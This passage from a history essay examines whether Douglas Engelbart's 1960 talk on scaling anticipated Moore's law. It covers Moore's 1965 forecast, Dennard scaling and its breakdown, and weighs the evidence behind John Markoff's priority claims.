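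This argument does not depend on scaling, because even a small change in one part of the system can alter what is useful in the others. Scaling adds a reason to expect trouble when the change is large. Landau and Clegg record Engelbart saying that issues of scale made it "imperative" for human systems and tools to evolve together, because a rapid change might otherwise unbalance an organisation until it fell apart. In 1986 he gave the same warning in historical terms, saying that people had once had generations to adapt their customs to a new technology, but that technology was now improving too quickly for that, so they would have to redesign their ways of working deliberately.

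The comparison with physics is limited because Engelbart had no scaling rule for organisations. An engineer can calculate how thick a giant's legs must be, but Engelbart could not calculate how much faster a computer had to be before an office needed new methods. He proposed to find out by experiment, with his own group as the first subjects.

One of the group's experiments reversed the brick test. Engelbart reasoned that if a slow tool held people back, a faster one might help them do more. He designed a five-key keyset for one hand, whose keys the user pressed together in different combinations while the other hand moved the mouse. Users had to learn a code for the alphabet, so he was asking them to change their skills as well as their equipment. He recalled that his six-year-old children learned the code in less than a week. When SRI used the keyset in the early 1960s to test whether computers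 could help people learn physical skills, everyone learned it so quickly that the researchers could not tell who had had the computer's help.

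## How the talk came to be read as a forecast of Moore's law, 1965 to 2026

The magazine *Electronics* published Engelbart's letter about drawing computing power from a wall socket in 1961. Four years later it published *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits* (1965), the forecast that journalists have since compared with Engelbart's talk. Gordon Moore, then director of research and development at Fairchild, wrote it for the magazine's 35th anniversary. He had already made the prediction to a local professional society on 2 December 1964, according to Live Science's *Computer scientist lays out 'Moore's law'*.

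### What Moore forecast

Moore wanted to know how many components a manufacturer should put on one chip to make each component as cheap as possible. A chip with ten components needs nearly the same amount of silicon and packaging as a chip with five, so at first each added component lowers the average cost. But one bad component can ruin the whole chip, so the manufacturer has to throw away a larger share of chips as they become more complex, and eventually the cost per component rises again.

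In a hypothetical example, a chip costs $10 to make and package, and each component on it has a 98% chance of working. With 10 components, 82% of the chips work, and each component on a working chip costs $1.22. With 50 components, only 36% of the chips work, but the cost per component falls to 55 cents. With 200, fewer than 2% work, and the cost per component rises to $2.84. If better manufacturing then raises each component's chance of working to 99.9%, the cost per component is lowest with 1,000 components, at less than 3 cents, although no component has become smaller.

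In 1965, Moore estimated that the cost per component was lowest on a chip with 50 components. He expected this lowest-cost number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much. The Computer History Museum's *1965* describes how he drew a line through five points for the years 1959 to 1964 and found that the number was doubling every year. Ten more doublings would take it from about 64 to about 65,000 by 1975. In 2003, Moore recalled that he had never expected the line to be precise. He had wanted to show that putting a lot of components on one chip would be the cheap way to build electronics.

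Moore's forecast hardly depended on shrinking components. He wrote in *Electronics* that manufacturers could already place transistors two thousandths of an inch apart, or 250,000 to the square inch. At that spacing, 65,000 components would fit in about a quarter of a square inch if the wiring went in layers above them and took up no extra room. Manufacturers also had to get more working chips from each wafer, which he thought required only engineering effort.

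Moore asked whether tens of thousands of components on a chip would overheat, and answered in part that a smaller circuit could run faster for the same power per unit of area. This is his article's only remark about the effects of size, and the closest it comes to the subject of Engelbart's talk.

In 1975 Moore reviewed the forecast, which had held up well. He gave several reasons for the growth, including larger chips, finer lines and what he called "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the silicon. He thought cleverness had contributed more than either of the other two. He now expected annual doubling to continue for five more years, then slow to a doubling every two years. He later explained that he had allowed the five years because he expected a new kind of memory chip to succeed, but the chip proved unreliable and the slowdown came at once.

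The physicist Carver Mead gave Moore's law its name. Chip makers came to treat the law as a schedule they had to keep, which made the forecast partly self-fulfilling.

### A rule for shrinking transistors

The physics of shrinking became a practical guide for chip designers in 1974, when Robert Dennard's group at IBM published its paper on constant-field scaling. Constant-field scaling applies to the MOS transistor, now the standard type in computer chips. A voltage on the transistor's gate, an electrode separated from the silicon by a thin insulator, draws charge into the silicon beneath it and opens a channel for current. M. M. Atalla and D. Kahng of Bell Laboratories invented the device in 1959 and presented it in 1960, the year of Engelbart's talk.

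In *Technologies and Computing Paradigms*, Etiemble (2022) calculates the effects of one generation of chip scaling under Dennard's rule, with lengths and voltage both falling to 0.7 of their previous values. The middle column of the table gives his results, rounded. The right-hand column gives the results of the same formulas when voltage stays constant.

| Quantity | Voltage falls with size | Voltage stays the same |
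|---|---|---|
| Lengths | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Voltage | × 0.7 | × 1 |
| Area of a transistor | × 0.5 | × 0.5 |
| Capacitance | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Operating frequency | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.5 | × 1 |
| Power per unit of chip area | × 1 | × 2 |

A circuit's switching power is proportional to its capacitance, its frequency and the square of its voltage. When the voltage falls along with the capacitance, the power per transistor falls to 0.7 × 1.4 × 0.7², or about half, of its previous value. The designer can therefore fit twice as many transistors into the same area and run them 40% faster without producing more heat.

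Unlike a plain resistor and capacitor, Dennard's transistors get faster as they shrink. Their voltage and current fall by the same factor, so their resistance (voltage divided by current) stays the same. Their capacitance still falls, which shortens the delay.

Ted Hoff, one of the designers of Intel's first microprocessor, has summed up the gains described in the IBM paper. Shrinking the smallest features from 5 micrometres to 1 would fit 25 times as many circuits on the same area of silicon, each using a twenty-fifth of the power and running five times as fast. The chip would then have 125 times the performance, at what he hoped would be about the same cost.

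The rule stopped working in the mid-2000s because designers could no longer lower the supply voltage. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and the leakage grows roughly tenfold for every tenth of a volt cut from the voltage that turns it on. Moore warned in 2003 that the power lost to leakage was climbing steeply, and he guessed that supply voltages would stop falling at around one volt. Etiemble dates the change to the 90-nanometre generation of chips, which reached production at about that time.

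With the voltage fixed, each new generation would have doubled the heat from every square millimetre, as the right-hand column shows. Manufacturers avoided this mainly by giving up most of the gain in frequency. Processors ran at 3 gigahertz in 2008 and at no more than 5 or 6 in 2022. Designers used the extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on one chip. Etiemble roughly estimates that four small cores can do twice as much as one large core that uses the same area and power as all four, but only if a program can divide its work among them.

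Transistors have kept shrinking. In 2021 IBM announced a "2-nanometre" technology that could fit 50 billion transistors on a chip, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began volume production of its own 2-nanometre generation in late 2025. These names no longer match the size of any part of the transistor. Few companies can still afford to compete, and by 2021 only TSMC and Samsung could make the most advanced chips. In 2026 a new generation still brings more transistors, but not the large, automatic gains in speed expected under Dennard's rule.

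### How Engelbart entered the story

John Markoff, a technology reporter for *The New York Times*, did the most to connect Engelbart with Moore's law. His *It's Moore's Law, but Another Had the Idea First* (2005) appeared in the newspaper the day before the fortieth anniversary of Moore's article. Markoff wrote that Engelbart "had made a similar observation" before Moore did, and that Moore had heard Engelbart lecture on the subject, "possibly in 1960". By 21 April at least one blogger was suggesting that Moore might have got the idea from Engelbart.

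Markoff's history of personal computing, *What the Dormouse Said*, came out on the same day. In it he wrote that Engelbart "had arrived at the same conclusion six years earlier" than Moore, but also that these insights came too early and "were lost in history", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Moore had learned from them.

The book gives a much fuller account of the talk's origins. Ken Shoulders, a colleague at SRI, wanted to use electron beams to make millions of microscopic switches at a time, each no more than a micrometre across. Engelbart at first thought the plan was too far in the future, then began to wonder what would happen to flat circuits as they shrank. He wrote a short paper on the subject, and an Air Force research official who had read it asked to meet him. He then received his first research grant, of $25,000, which makes it more likely that the Air Force paid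 for his scaling study.

Markoff also describes Engelbart's letters to the conference. In October 1959 Engelbart sent an abstract to Tudor Finch of Bell Laboratories, who chaired the programme committee. He explained that he was not working directly on miniaturisation and could not judge how valuable his message was. But he had presented the ideas in Austin that May, and he did not think people found them "old hat". In November a committee member worried that the audience would not understand the word "similitude", and Engelbart offered to replace it with "dimensional analysis". Finch told him to keep the original title.

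These letters are much better evidence than Markoff's description of the talk. Markoff writes that Engelbart asked the audience what would happen if the room became ten times larger, and that he received a long ovation at the end. Engelbart told Landau and Clegg only that he liked to ask visitors this question. Markoff's scene probably comes from Engelbart's memory, or Hewitt Crane's, more than forty years after the talk.

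Other writers soon repeated the claim. In *The Dream of a Lifetime* (MIT Technology Review, 2005), a review of the book, the computer scientist Bill Joy wrote that Engelbart "came to the same conclusion that Moore would". A *New York Times* article of August 2009 credited Engelbart with making the prediction in 1959. Wikipedia's article on Moore's law cited the *Times* article in November 2011, in a passage that the History of Information website reproduces in *Gordon Moore Promulgates "Moore's Law"*. At that time, the Wikipedia article said only that Moore "may have heard" Engelbart's lecture.

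In a *New York Times* article of September 2015, Markoff (2015) dropped the earlier doubt about Moore's attendance, placing him "in the audience that day" and writing that he later "quantified the scaling principle". Markoff gave no evidence for this greater certainty. He wrote that Engelbart had theorised that smaller circuits would be faster, use less power and cost less to make, "all at an accelerating pace". He also misdated Moore's 1975 revision to 1995. Wikipedia's editors now also state as fact that Moore was there.

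Physics Today's *New York Times writer looks across the Moore's law "abyss"* (2015) summarised Markoff's article at length without mentioning Engelbart, so physicists who read only the summary might never have heard of his part in the story.

The Doug Engelbart Institute makes the largest claim. Its *Engelbart's Law* credits Engelbart with predicting, before Moore, that digital technology would become ever smaller and more affordable, and adds that "he actually did the math". The rest of the "law" concerns the effects on society, and no part of it gives a figure for how fast the technology would improve.

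### Whether Engelbart was first

The main weakness in the case for Engelbart's priority is that none of these writers says the talk gave a rate of shrinking, a date or a doubling period, the kinds of numbers that make up Moore's law.

Dividing every length by *k* makes room for *k*² times as many components, but similitude does not determine how long the shrinking takes. Moore's forecast gives the number of components in a particular year as 64 × 2<sup>*t*</sup>, where *t* is the number of years after 1965. Deriving the forecast from similitude would require knowing how *k* grows with time, how much larger chips would become, and how much better their designs would use the space.

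Moore said in 2003 that the industry had long halved its dimensions about every six years, so that four times as many components fitted into the same area. At that pace, shrinking alone gives about ten times as many components in ten years, but in 1965 he had forecast a thousand times as many. Larger chips and better designs would have to provide the remaining factor of a hundred.

Others had come closer to a forecast before Engelbart spoke. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that by the end of the century computers would be able to store about a billion bits. In June 1959 Jack Staller of the aerospace firm American Bosch ARMA described the task as shrinking a roomful of computing equipment to the size of a suitcase, then a shoe box, and finally something that would fit in the palm of the hand, though he gave no timetable. Engelbart read Staller's paper that summer, according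 to Markoff.

Even Markoff's reconstruction contains little forecasting. In it, Engelbart warns the audience that designers will meet new constraints as they scale components down, and promises surprises. Markoff does write that Engelbart was now certain there would be enough computing capacity for everyone, but only when describing the flight home.

Engelbart's private conclusion that shrinking components would be worthwhile was still a good one, and there is good evidence that he reached it before most engineers. He took Shoulders's plan to make microscopic parts by the million seriously when many colleagues thought it was crazy. By April 1961 he was telling readers of *Electronics* that people might one day own small computers, four years before Moore mentioned home computers in the same magazine.

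The chips of 1960 could not have improved simply by shrinking. In *From circuit miniaturization to the scalable IC*, a history from Bell Laboratories, Murphy, Haggan and Troutman (2000) argue that the original integrated circuit "actually could not" be scaled. Its designers were trying to shrink resistors and capacitors to the size of the transistor, but the whole circuit could not keep shrinking until engineers invented new transistor structures. Five years after the integrated circuit was invented, IBM and AT&T were still planning to use separate transistors instead.

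The direction of the current helps explain why. Manufacturers draw a chip's pattern with light, and a finer pattern makes its parts shorter and narrower. In the first integrated circuits, the thickness of a transistor's base limited its speed. The base lay flat under the surface, so a finer pattern did not make it thinner. In an MOS transistor, the current flows sideways beneath the gate, so a finer pattern shortens its path. The Computer History Museum records that Thomas Stanley of RCA pointed out this advantage in 1962.

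This history does not contradict Engelbart's general principle that a large enough change in size calls for a new design, but he probably did not foresee in 1960 how chips would improve. The transistor that made steady scaling possible was barely out of the laboratory, and neither the accounts of his talk nor the lists of his papers mention it.

Dennard is a better comparison than Moore, because he and Engelbart both asked how a device's behaviour depends on its size. The Computer History Museum calls Dennard's 1974 paper the first attempt to relate shrinking to power and performance. That overstates the paper's originality if Engelbart discussed speed in 1960, as he remembered, and it also seems inconsistent with the museum's mention of Stanley. But Dennard's group gave designers a complete rule for shrinking an actual transistor, including how to adjust the voltage, and there is no sign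 that Engelbart had one.

### Whether Moore heard him, and whether it mattered

Moore's recollection does not establish whether he attended the talk. In his 2003 address to the conference, he said that he had missed the first few meetings because chemists like him knew little about circuits, but that he went to several in the early 1960s, once chemists had begun making circuits themselves. Those may have included the February 1960 meeting, or he may have started with a later one.

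It is plausible but unproven that Moore attended the talk in 1960. Engelbart kept a Fairchild paper on integrated circuits among his notes from around that time, which suggests that the firm sent people to Philadelphia. Markoff may also have learned of the lecture from Moore, since "possibly in 1960" is how people tend to date something from 45 years earlier. But Markoff named no source in that sentence, and Engelbart could equally have told him. Moore could also have heard Engelbart speak on another occasion.

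Even if Moore attended the talk, he may not have based his forecast on it. He did not mention Engelbart in the 1965 article, or in 2003 when he told the same conference that had hosted Engelbart how he had come to draw his curve. He credited his job, which gave him a better view than most people had of where integrated circuits were going. He seems never to have named Engelbart as a source in print.

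Moore also did not need the talk. He worked from Fairchild's experience of what chips cost and how many of them failed, which Engelbart did not have. The only part of the 1965 article that Engelbart could easily have inspired is the remark about the speed of smaller circuits, but by then Stanley had already analysed how transistors scale, and Moore's laboratory had been making integrated circuits for several years.
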